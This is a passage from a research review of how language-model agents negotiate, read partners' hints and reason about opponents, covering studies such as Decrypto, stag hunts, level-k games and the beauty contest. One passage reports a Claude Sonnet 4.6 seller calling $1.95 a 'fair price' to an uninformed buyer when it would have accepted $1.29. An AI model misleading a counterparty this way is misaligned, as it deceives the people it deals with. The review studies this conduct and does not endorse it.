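| Also its price limit | 96.7% | 18.2% |

GPT-5, from August 2025, gained about eight percentage points from knowing every hidden fact except the limit, and another 33 from knowing the limit too. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, gained nothing even from knowing the limit, although it could report all the hidden facts almost perfectly. GPT-4o mini therefore failed to act on correct beliefs, while GPT-5 could act on them very well when the right move was obvious.

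An agent that knows its partner's limit only has to offer a price just inside it. A ranking of ten preferences doesn't determine a particular offer, so the agent has to search for a good package. This difference could explain much of the contrast with the car sales. The published prompts for those sales described even an agent's own preferences in ranked groups without exact weights, which made it hard to calculate what a trade was worth.

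The simulated partner may also have been easier to exploit than a person, because it never walked away from an offer within its limit. A person who realised that the other side was taking 97% of the surplus might refuse on principle.

Frontier models from 2026 also benefited more from knowing their partner's hidden characteristics than from good estimates of them. Each round, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the best possible estimate of these characteristics based on the negotiation so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between the model and a near-optimal reference player. When they revealed the actual characteristics, the model outperformed that player. Claude Opus 4.7 may have been poor at acting on probabilities, or the best estimate may have been too vague to help much.

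Accurate beliefs didn't guarantee good deals. Of the 13 models, Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its partner but captured 60.1% of the surplus, compared with 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

When two language models negotiate, the share of the surplus that an informed buyer gets varies with the company that made them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models. The agents had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew what demand would be. When copies of the same model negotiated, buyers captured an average of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. The buyer always had this information, so these figures don't show how much it helped.

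Those agents captured 95.4% of the available surplus, before subtracting losses from delay. Liang and Xu gave them the payoff formulas, whereas the car-sale agents worked from ranked lists. This suggests that models can find efficient deals across two terms when they can calculate what each term is worth.

### Lack of skill or lack of desire

In the car sales, sellers usually moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted. DeepSeek-R1 buyers were accommodating too, but Qwen3 buyers usually moved their offers away from what they believed the seller wanted. Cosentino and colleagues treat the sellers' behaviour as a failure of strategy, but it could also reflect a tendency to cooperate, since joint welfare rose in completed deals.

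The prompts gave agents competing goals. The list of the partner's preferences came with advice to "MAXIMIZE YOUR OWN utility" and keep as much of the surplus as possible. But the basic prompt also included the line "Making a deal is important!" and an instruction to converge on mutually beneficial terms, so an agent that made concessions to secure a deal was following part of its instructions.

In *TERMS-Bench*, 12 of the 13 models captured more surplus as sellers than as buyers, so a general habit of serving customers can't be the whole explanation. Newer models do sometimes exploit a partner. GPT-5 took nearly everything once it knew the partner's limit. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller would have accepted $1.29 but told an uninformed buyer that $1.95 was a "fair price".

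Asking an agent to bargain harder may not get better terms. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, some of whom had asked for aggressive bargaining. These employees' agents didn't pay significantly less when buying. They got about $6 more per item when selling, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices the employees had set.

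The choice of model made a clearer difference. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price in the market was $12. Both models worked from the same kind of short interview with their owners, so the stronger one got better terms without extra information about the other side.

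## How well do agents interpret clues and messages from others?

A negotiating agent usually has to work out what its partner wants from what the partner says, although researchers can tell it directly. A speaker must judge what the listener already knows, and the listener must judge why the speaker chose those words. Clue-giving games test both skills, and some add a rival who hears every clue.

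### A clue for one listener

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns the board game Decrypto into a test for language models. In this three-player version, Alice and Bob are teammates who share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Eve, the eavesdropper, doesn't know the keywords. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives one public hint for each digit. Bob and Eve separately guess the code, and then everyone sees the code and both guesses. Eve wins if she guesses correctly twice or Bob guesses wrongly twice. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns.

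In the researchers' example, the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, and the code is 4-1-3. Alice's hints are "two", "clone" and "AC/DC".

| Hint | Keyword | The link Bob can find | What Eve might make of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 4, plane | A geometric plane has two dimensions | Little, if the earlier hints for 4 were about aircraft |
| clone | 1, star | Programmers can "clone" or "star" a project on the website GitHub | Little, if the earlier hints for 1 were about the night sky |
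| AC/DC | 3, thunder | The band recorded "Thunderstruck" | Electricity, if an earlier hint for 3 was "lightning" |

The researchers tailored these hints to a particular Bob. They were writing for readers who probably use GitHub, and they hoped anyone else would think of the clone troopers in Star Wars. Eve can only look for links to earlier hints, so on the first turn, when there are none, she has a one in 24 chance of guessing the code.

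Bob can also learn from what Alice would have avoided. Suppose the hint is "fusion", which fits both star (nuclear fusion) and jazz (a style of jazz). The earlier hints for jazz were "trumpet" and "blues", so Eve will probably connect "fusion" with them. Say she would pick jazz with probability 0.8 and star with probability 0.2. Lupu and colleagues give a formula in which Alice favours hints that Eve is likely to misread. In its simplest form, Bob's probability that Alice means star is

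0.5 × (1 − 0.2) / [0.5 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8)] = 0.8.

If Bob considered only what the words mean, he would be at 0.5. To reach 0.8, he has to think about what Alice expects Eve to think.

### Playing with models and people

Lupu and colleagues ran games between language models, testing Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, all from 2024, and the small relative of DeepSeek-R1 that Riemer and colleagues also used. Eve won most of the games, often because Alice's hints were too obvious. In one game, Llama 3.1 8B, playing Alice, had already given the hints "steed", "charger" and "mount" for the keyword "horse". It added "beast" when Eve was one correct guess from winning. Varying the prompts in 625 ways had little effect on how long the two Llama models' games lasted.

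The researchers compared the models with simple programs based on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. The program playing Alice picks a random noun from the 16 closest to the keyword, excluding any that are closer to another keyword. The program playing Bob picks the keyword closest to each hint. Teams of these programs outperformed all the language-model teams.

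That comparison favours the programs, because two programs that share an embedding can't misunderstand each other. Their advantage disappeared when they had to decode hints from people. The researchers took these hints from games that ten pairs of people played against Llama 3.1 70B, and replayed those games with a model or program in Bob's place. The figures for the models are averages of three runs.

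| Who decoded the human hints | Wrong guesses in ten games | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original human partner | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% | 4.7 |
| Program using GloVe embeddings | 20 | 0% | 3.1 |
| Program using Word2Vec embeddings | 20 | 0% | 2.7 |

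Both programs made twenty wrong guesses as Bob, so they lost every game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, made almost as few mistakes as the people did. Ten games is a small sample, and replaying them puts the models at a disadvantage, since a human Alice could adjust her hints after her human partner's mistakes but not after a model's.

The language models intercepted more codes than the word-embedding programs when they played Eve, the eavesdropper, against the same human hints. DeepSeek-R1 intercepted 15 codes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 14, compared with 8 for Word2Vec and 9 for GloVe.

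### What the eavesdropper knows

Lupu and colleagues also adapted two experiments from developmental psychology. In the Smarties task, a child sees a sweet box, discovers that it contains pencils, and then says what they first thought was inside or what another child would think. In the Decrypto version, Eve first guessed the keywords. In separate prompts, the researchers revealed the keywords and asked what Eve had thought they were, or what a second eavesdropper would think.

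Most models did well under lenient scoring, which accepted any answer other than the true keywords. No model passed more than 10% of the time under strict scoring, which required the answer to match Eve's original guess. The strict result is hard to interpret because the model answered each question without seeing its other answers. It had to reconstruct the guess with no record of it, whereas a child in the Smarties task remembers expecting sweets.

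The other experiment gives clearer evidence of a failure. It was based on Piaget's three-mountain problem, in which a child describes how a landscape looks from someone else's position. After giving her hints, Alice had to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed correctly on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would be right on nearly every turn. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve could only guess at random. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the four secret keywords among the things "the interceptor knows". OpenAI's o1 still predicted a correct guess when the prompt stressed that Eve did not know the keywords.

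Llama 3.1 70B nevertheless had the lowest prediction accuracy. Always predicting success would be right about 52% of the time. But a model that recognizes that Eve is guessing at random can't predict which code she will pick, so it will usually be wrong. Models that confuse Eve's knowledge with their own therefore score higher on accuracy.

If Alice expects Eve to understand its hints, it should also choose different ones. Lupu and colleagues count not doing so as a second failure, but the models made their predictions only after choosing the hints and may not have considered Eve until then.

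The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that training on problems with definite answers may have taught reasoning models to always find one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) gives some related evidence from written theory-of-mind tests, where reasoning models generally did no better than similar models without reasoning. On one test, DeepSeek-R1 did much better without the multiple-choice options, so the format may explain part of the failure.

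The finding that reasoning models are worse at taking Eve's perspective is based on models released by early 2025. The 2026 conference abstract of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* repeats the finding, and van Duijn and colleagues still cited the 2025 results in October 2026. Neither gives scores for newer models.

### Agreeing on a word without talking

A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to pick it. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test newer models. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The prompts tell both players who knows what.

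| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a tailor's word, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither player | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Fourteen models played ten scenarios under each condition with three kinds of prompt: requests for a direct answer, for step-by-step reasoning, and for reasoning about what the other player knew and would do. Two players choosing at random would match 25% of the time and both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

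With every prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model tested, agreed on the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models succeeded in about 20% to 30% of games. The player with more information often caused the failure by choosing its own word or the shared one. In one such game, a tailor wrongly wrote that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, and chose "fabric".

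The choice of prompt mattered most when neither player knew the other's profession. With direct answers or ordinary step-by-step reasoning, almost all the models failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. When prompted to consider the other player's knowledge, most models reached success rates of 10% to 30%. Across the conditions, reasoning tended to reduce matches on unexpected words, but it reliably led to the expected word only in the most capable models. Weaker models often followed the instruction to think about the other player but got that player's knowledge wrong. In many other failed games, the models correctly tracked what both players knew but still chose different words.

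The expected word is less obvious when neither player knows the other's profession. A tailor who notices "scalpel" could guess that the other player is a surgeon, and a surgeon who notices "fabric" could guess that the other is a tailor. Both might then choose "stitches". They would win, but Rocca and colleagues would count it as a match on the wrong word. The study has no human results to show which word people would choose.

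Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and classified the models' reasoning, so its high score may partly reflect agreement with its own idea of the obvious answer. This matters less when only the tailor knows both professions, because the reasons for choosing "scalpel" are much clearer.

### Public reports in a stag hunt

An agent can also use messages to judge whether its partners are cooperating. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied this in stag hunts lasting up to four rounds. In the paper's main example, at least three of five agents must hunt stag for the hunt to succeed. Each stag hunter earns 4 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while hunting hare always earns 2. The agents announce their choices in turn, so later speakers can respond to earlier ones.

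The researchers selected some agents and had a program reverse every choice those agents made. The program changed both the public report and the move that counted towards the result, and the model then wrote a new justification to match. The agents didn't know this was happening.

To see how sensibly the agents responded, the researchers calculated how likely other agents must be to report stag before it becomes the better choice. Call that probability q. An agent needs at least two of the other four to join it, and because success pays twice as much as hare, the chance of this must be at least one half. If the others choose independently, the condition is

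1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³ ≥ 1/2,

which gives a cutoff of about 0.39. An agent that estimates q from the reports it has heard should therefore hunt hare after one stag report out of three, and stag after two out of four.

Across all group sizes, the agents' choices matched this kind of rule on 82.9% of 2,852 turns. The match rose to 84.6% when the estimate also used earlier rounds, and to 85.0% when it gave more weight to agents whose past reports had matched the group's result. With that last version of the estimate, GPT-5.2's choices matched the rule 95.7% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B's matched only about 62% of the time with any of the three versions.

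A high match rate doesn't show that an agent is calculating a cutoff, since always hunting stag would match the rule whenever most reports were of stag. Six of the seven models generally became more likely to hunt stag as the reported level of cooperation rose past the cutoff, which is more informative than the match rate.

The rule can also recommend the wrong move because it ignores how later speakers will react. Suppose the fourth speaker has heard one stag report out of three, so the rule recommends hare. If the fourth speaker chooses stag instead, the fifth will see two stag hunters and can earn a guaranteed 4 by joining them. Stag is then the better choice for the fourth speaker too, provided the fifth understands this and the program doesn't reverse its move.

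When the program reversed four of the five agents' choices, the original choices would have succeeded in 78% of rounds, but the group succeeded in only 12%. Most of that gap comes directly from the reversals, because reversing three or more choices makes the hunt fail even if all five agents chose stag. An observer who saw only the public moves would badly underestimate the agents' willingness to cooperate.

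The agents had good reason to believe the reports, because the reported moves were the ones that counted towards the score. The experiment therefore tests how agents respond to unexpected behaviour and provides little evidence about whether they can detect a lie. The agents were too optimistic in their responses. Those whose moves the program left alone averaged 1.70 points a turn when it reversed the moves of three others and 1.44 when it reversed four, although they could have earned 2 by always hunting hare. However, their prompt told them to help the group reach the best equilibrium, so they may have kept choosing stag out of obedience as much as misplaced trust.

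### Mistakes about the rules

An agent can understand a clue and still lose because it writes its answer incorrectly. In one Decrypto game, Llama 3.1 8B, playing Eve, correctly matched three hints to keywords 4, 2 and 1 but then guessed 1-2-4, which counted as a failed interception.

Such errors were common in a 2025 competition that Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026) describe in *MINDGAMES*. The competition attracted 944 agents from 76 teams and included four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields. In Codenames, a player gives one-word clues to help a teammate pick the right words on a board. In Secret Mafia, most players try to identify a hidden minority. The fourth game was a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players can send messages.

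| Game in the final stage | Games with at least one recorded error | How the arena handled invalid moves |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | It allowed one retry, then ended the game |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | It replaced them with cooperation |
| Codenames | 38.6% | It ended the game immediately after an illegal clue |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | It corrected some and penalised repeated errors |

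Some agents may have broken the rules in the prisoner's dilemma even though its figure is zero, because an agent that intended to defect but wrote its move in the wrong format would appear to have cooperated.

In Codenames, a player that gave away a hidden word lost for giving an illegal clue, whether or not it understood what its teammate knew. In2AI, the leading team in the small-model division, played 69 games, of which 34 ended because of opponents' errors and four because of its own. Its ranking therefore reflects its ability to avoid illegal clues as well as its skill at giving good ones.

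The problem was worse in Secret Mafia. Other players made errors in 129 of the 130 games played by the top small-model agent, and 61 ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual eight to twelve. The agent therefore had little chance to show whether it could read the other players.

Some Mafia agents also revealed their roles by including private reasoning in their public messages. Several teams prevented this by having their harness publish only the part meant for others. This suggests that the agents revealed their roles because they lacked a reliable way to keep their reasoning private, not necessarily because they failed to consider what the other players would learn.

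Agents also showed signs of difficulty in interpreting other players. One team reported that changes to its agent raised the agent's win rate as a villager, who must work out who is lying, from 16% to 60%. As a member of the mafia, who already knows the other members, it won 88% to 96% of the time. This difference is consistent with deduction being harder, but the game also favoured the mafia.

In2AI tried to separate the two kinds of error during training. Its system penalised illegal clues, but didn't score a legal clue if the teammate's reply was unreadable because, without a guess, there was no way to tell whether the clue had worked. The resulting agent, based on the small model Qwen3 8B, also won the unrestricted division for Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma, ahead of an entry that used GPT-5 with prompts.

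*Agent Island* reports more recent results from a game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion. Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 earned a skill rating of 5.64, far ahead of second-placed GPT-5.2 at 3.10. The rating measures success in the whole game, so GPT-5.5 may have won by understanding its rivals better, persuading them more effectively, or both.

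## How many steps of reasoning about each other's reasoning help?

In Decrypto, Alice has to consider how Eve will interpret a hint, and Bob can consider how Alice expected Eve to interpret it. The players could keep adding such steps indefinitely. When two players must coordinate their choices, an extra step can help them both or ruin the result, depending on how many steps the other player takes.

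### Choosing differently

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built agents with a fixed order of theory of mind and had them play a simple repeated game. In each round, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each scores 5 if their choices differ and 0 if they match, much as two drivers meeting on a narrow road can pass only if they swerve to different sides of the road.

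Each game starts as if both agents had just chosen the same option, say A. In the basic version, an agent sees only its partner's last choice.

| Agent's order | What it assumes about its partner | What it expects the partner to choose | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, so it takes the last choice as given | A | B |
| 1 | The partner is order 0 | B | A |
| 2 | The partner is order 1 | A | B |

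Two order 1 agents each wait for the other to switch, so both choose A again. Since nothing has changed, they do the same in every later round. Two order 0 agents also collide, because both switch to B and then both switch back.

When an order 0 agent plays with an order 1 agent, they succeed immediately. The order 0 agent switches to B while the order 1 agent stays with A. In the next round, the order 0 agent sees that its partner chose A and keeps choosing B, as its partner expects, so they score in every round.

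Mu and colleagues ran 15-round games with Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. They call a pair of agents aligned if one reasons exactly one step further than the other. Aligned pairs scored all 75 available points, and misaligned pairs scored 0. Two agents choosing at random would average 37.5, so agents that used the same number of steps did worse than chance. When the agents saw a count of all their partner's earlier choices instead of only the last one, misaligned pairs still averaged at most 22 points.

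The pattern also held in more complicated tasks. On a small grid where two agents had to get past each other within 30 steps, aligned pairs took about 6 to 8 steps and misaligned pairs took 23 to 30. In Overcooked, a game about preparing soup in a shared kitchen, the limit was 100 steps. Aligned pairs took 44 to 51 steps and misaligned pairs took 84 to 100.

In the A-or-B game, though, an order 2 agent always makes the same choice as an order 0 agent, so its deeper reasoning adds nothing. The outcome depends on one agent reacting while the other stays put.

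Alignment also mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option, C, and made the model's answers more random. Some misaligned pairs scored as much as 66 points. Order 1 and order 2 agents, although aligned, scored only 46.5 in one arrangement, below the average of 50 expected from random choices. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

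### An agent that estimates its partner's order

The order that fits an unfamiliar partner isn't known in advance, so Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that tracks three hypotheses about whether its partner is order 0, 1 or 2. In each round, the agent predicts the partner's choice under each hypothesis, uses the prediction from the hypothesis with the fewest past errors, and picks the option that fits that prediction. After the partner chooses, the agent adds an error to every hypothesis that predicted the wrong choice.

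Against an order 1 partner, the agent's scores fit the following sequence. The agent starts by assuming its partner is order 0, expects it to switch to B, and chooses A. The partner also chooses A, so they collide. The order 1 hypothesis is now the only one without an error, so the agent expects its partner to stay with A, chooses B, and scores in the remaining 14 rounds, for a total of 70. It scored 75 with order 0 and order 2 partners because its first guess worked.

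Two of these adaptive agents scored 0 when they played each other. If both break ties in favour of order 0, they keep switching at the same time.

| Round | Errors so far for orders 0, 1 and 2 | Order each agent assumes | What each expects | What both choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B | A |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | A | B |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | A | B |
| 4 | 2, 1, 2 | 1 | B | A |

Each agent's estimate reasonably summarizes what its partner has done so far, but it is out of date by the next round because the partner is learning too.

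A second version of the agent picks among the hypotheses at random, favouring those with fewer errors. Each error cuts a hypothesis's weight to about 37% of what it was. In the first round, each agent chooses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, so a pair has a 4/9 chance of choosing differently. Once they choose differently, each agent's evidence supports what it is already doing. Two such agents averaged 68 points, and this version lost only a few points with fixed-order partners.

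### When interests conflict

All of these tasks are fully cooperative. Both agents always receive the same reward, so neither has any reason to mislead the other about how it reasons, or to change how it reasons once the two work well together.

That safety disappears if the payoffs change slightly, so that when the choices differ, the agent with A scores 10 and the agent with B scores 7. A partner that always repeats A looks like an order 1 agent. The first adaptive agent gives way after one collision and takes B for the other 14 rounds, so it earns 98 points while its partner earns 140. A partner that understood this would have reason to keep repeating A, no matter how deeply it could reason.

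In a game of pure conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors, no pair of orders of reasoning suits both players. The player that is one step ahead wins, and the loser has a reason to change its order, so an agent's estimate of its opponent's order is useful only until the opponent adjusts.

### GPT-5 against people

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested models in two games of this more competitive kind. They compared 2,099 model runs, collected between August and October 2025, with results from 251 people.

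In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. To do well, the employee has to anticipate the employer's choice. The employer was a program that, over 150 rounds, tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for what its own past choices would lead the employee to expect. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round against this order 2 opponent, which was not significantly different from people's average of about 27.

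In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against programs of order 0, 1 and 2. As the programs became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse. The researchers fitted a model of recursive reasoning to the choices. Where the result was clear, GPT-5 was usually reasoning one step beyond its opponent, whichever program it faced. People did this reliably only against the order 0 program.

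GPT-5 had advantages in this comparison. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Each GPT-5 run also faced a single opponent, whereas people played all three in turn, so GPT-5 never had to notice that its opponent had changed. The players who most often reasoned at the right depth didn't score significantly more than others in the same group. GPT-5 clearly played better than people here, but the evidence that it did so by adjusting its depth of reasoning is weaker.

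### Wrong predictions, better results

Sohail and colleagues also tried social chain-of-thought, the prompt that had helped GPT-4 take turns. In the inspection game, the prompt raised the payoffs of all three models they tested both with and without it.

| Model | Points per round without the prompt | With the prompt | Predictions of the employer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
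| DeepSeek's chat model | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

The researchers credit the prompt with improving the models' reasoning about their opponent. That could be true of GPT-4.1. But Gemini predicted the employer's choice less accurately than chance and still gained 8.2 points a round, so accurate prediction can't explain its gain. The same is true of the DeepSeek model.

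A better explanation may be that the prompt made the models less predictable. Without it, DeepSeek's model chose to work in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, so the employer could learn to inspect them almost every time. With the prompt, they worked in 39.6% and 46.6% of rounds. Across the models and people, groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. A model that makes a new prediction each round will probably vary its choices, which makes it harder to catch even when the predictions are wrong. Asking models to vary their choices without predicting anything would test this.

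The result also shows that inferring an agent's order from its play can mislead. Under the prompt, Gemini's choices best fitted an order 2 player, one that anticipates how its opponent will react, but its stated predictions about its opponent were wrong more often than not.

In rock-paper-scissors, the prompt reduced the DeepSeek model's losses against more sophisticated opponents but made no significant difference to its overall score.

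### Evidence of a fixed depth

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models don't adjust their depth of reasoning at all. In his account, a model identifies the type of game, retrieves a depth associated with it, and keeps to that depth. He tested Qwen 2.5 models, released in 2024, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

In the beauty contest game, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. An order 1 player assumes the others pick at random and average 50, so he picks 33.3. An order 2 player expects the others to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2, and an order 3 player picks 14.8. The equilibrium is 0. People average about 37 when they first play.

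Larger models mostly chose lower numbers, but the largest settled on 44.4. We can't tell from that choice alone how many steps it reasoned, because 44.4 is two steps from a starting point of 100 (two-thirds of two-thirds of 100) but less than one step from 50.

Teo's evidence that depth stays fixed comes mainly from a ten-round public goods game. Players in groups of four could keep their 20 tokens or put them into a shared pool that returned 0.4 tokens to each player for every token contributed. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose slightly on average. The largest model usually kept contributing even in a round known to be the last, when a purely self-interested player would give nothing.

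If a model's contributions don't fall over time, that is weak evidence that it isn't learning about the other players. People give less over time partly because they see others giving less than they do. A model grouped with copies of itself has partners that contribute about as much as it does, so it may have no reason to give less. When Teo instead told the largest model how much others gave on average, it adjusted its own contribution about as strongly as people do.

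The last-round result is harder to explain away, but it may reflect a limitation of older or smaller models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, never cooperated in the final round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma games.

### Games that reveal depth

A game can measure how deeply a model reasons only if each order of reasoning leads to a different choice. Mu and colleagues' two-option game can't do this because orders 0 and 2 lead to the same choice. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed four games that keep the choices distinct for at least nine steps.

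In one game, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for naming exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 extra for naming exactly 1 less. An order 0 player ignores the bonus and names 70. An order 1 player names 68, an order 2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at order 10.

In this game, a player who reasons one step too few or too many can do worse than one who ignores the opponent. Against an order 5 opponent, who names 60, the best choice is 58, which earns 82 points. A player who reasons one step too few also names 60 and earns 60, while one who reasons a step too many names 56 and earns 56. Naming 70 without thinking about the opponent would have earned more than either. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from Colonel Blotto tournaments with more than 200 people. Reasoning at the right depth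 helped, but shallower or deeper reasoning had no clear advantage over primitive strategies. When the researchers added strategies from several popular language models, people still took all of the top ten places.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They either told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned or let it look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models made the choice one step of reasoning beyond their opponent's, as a range across the four models.

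| Game | Opponent's depth described | Depth inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a number, two players | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Naming a number, five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points by making demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when the prompt described the opponent's depth. It calculated each best response correctly but usually stopped one step short. It made the same one-step error against opponents of very different depths, so the cause probably isn't a limit on how far it can reason. The error also began at about the point where the prompts switched from describing the opponent's thinking in words to giving its level as a number. The model may have matched the stated level instead of going one beyond it.

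The scoring may partly explain the very low scores in the last two rows, which look like a failure to infer the opponent's depth. The researchers generated past moves using a formula that makes better choices more likely without ruling out worse ones. Under that formula, an order 1 opponent in the two-player number game names 68 about 96% of the time, so its depth is easy to recognise.

In the demand game, both players get what they ask for if their demands total 20 or less. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. An order 1 opponent's typical demand is 19, but it demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually asks for less. If it keeps playing that way, the best reply is 15, which earns about 10.5 points on average. The answer Zhang and Sarkar count as correct, 18, earns about 5.9. A model could therefore respond very well to the opponent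 it had observed and still get no credit.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that inference is harder for models than calculation. In its hide-and-seek game, which works like matching pennies, the opponents were programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. When GPT-5.4 knew the rules a program used to update its beliefs, it could reproduce the program's calculations almost perfectly. In a separate test of 54 decisions, telling GPT-5.4 what the opponent currently believed raised its share of best choices from 66.7% to 96.3%.

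Without that help, GPT-5.4 didn't reliably predict its opponent's actions better when it was also asked to report what the opponent believed. Its reports of those beliefs were less accurate than answering 50% every time. So asking a model to add a step of reasoning doesn't help much if it has to guess the belief that step depends on.

### Expecting people to be too rational

A model can also reason too many steps ahead because it overestimates the people it is playing with. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play the beauty contest. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to HSE University. They guessed about 18, compared with 37 for people, according to Teo's summary of the results.

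If the other players are people who average 37, the winning number is about 25. A guess of 18 is therefore too low, although it is closer than the average person's guess. The two-player game is easier because the lower number always wins, so a player can safely choose 0 without predicting the other's guess. Dagaev and colleagues report that the models failed to take advantage of this.

A model that guesses low may be repeating a familiar solution rather than expecting others to reason deeply. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested expectations directly by asking models to predict which of two gambles people had chosen. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, where 1 is a perfect correlation. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94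 with that rule when it reasoned step by step, and 0.28 when it answered directly. Reasoning seems to have led the model to work out what people ought to do. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had done.

People make a similar mistake about each other. When GPT-4o and human participants inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, their conclusions correlated at 0.97. A model's picture of people can therefore seem right to a human judge and still predict behaviour badly. The models tested were from 2024 and predicted choices between gambles with no other player involved, so the result may not carry over fully to games.

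Newer models still struggle against people in the beauty contest. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 20 models play against recorded human choices. Claude Opus 5 won 16% of its sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%, while the much older GPT-4.1 won 17%, the joint highest rate. Whether 17% is a good rate depends on the number of players in a session, but the more capable models didn't win more often. Overestimating people could explain this, although win rates alone don't show whether the models guessed too low.

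People may in turn adjust to what they expect of models. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found that people chose lower numbers in the beauty contest when they knew they were playing against language models. That lowers the winning number, so a model that expects people to choose lower numbers than they usually do will be less wrong about people who know they are playing against one.

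## Does giving an agent an explicit model of its partner help?

An agent that generally misjudges its partners might do better if given an accurate model of the one it is facing. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) was an early attempt to support theory of mind in multi-agent tasks by adding scaffolding around a language model. Later studies have tried several kinds of help, which differ in how much they leave the agent to work out for itself.

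A buyer that has dealt with a seller before can store an estimate of the seller's reliability, such as a score of 0.8, and it can simulate the seller's reply to each offer it is considering. It can also be advised or trained on how to use what it knows, for instance to stop haggling once a reliable seller calls a price final. A stored estimate alone looks unpromising, because writing models' beliefs about a partner into the prompt didn't reliably raise the models' payoffs in Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games.

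### Twenty negotiations with a saboteur

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested stored estimates with and without advice. Five parties, including a delivery company and a transport department, negotiated the terms of a public project. Each project had five issues with four options each, so there were 1,024 possible deals. Every party privately valued the deals on a scale up to 100 and had a threshold, the payoff it would get if the talks failed. In each of up to 15 rounds, one party proposed a deal and the other four voted on it. The deal passed if at most one voted against it.

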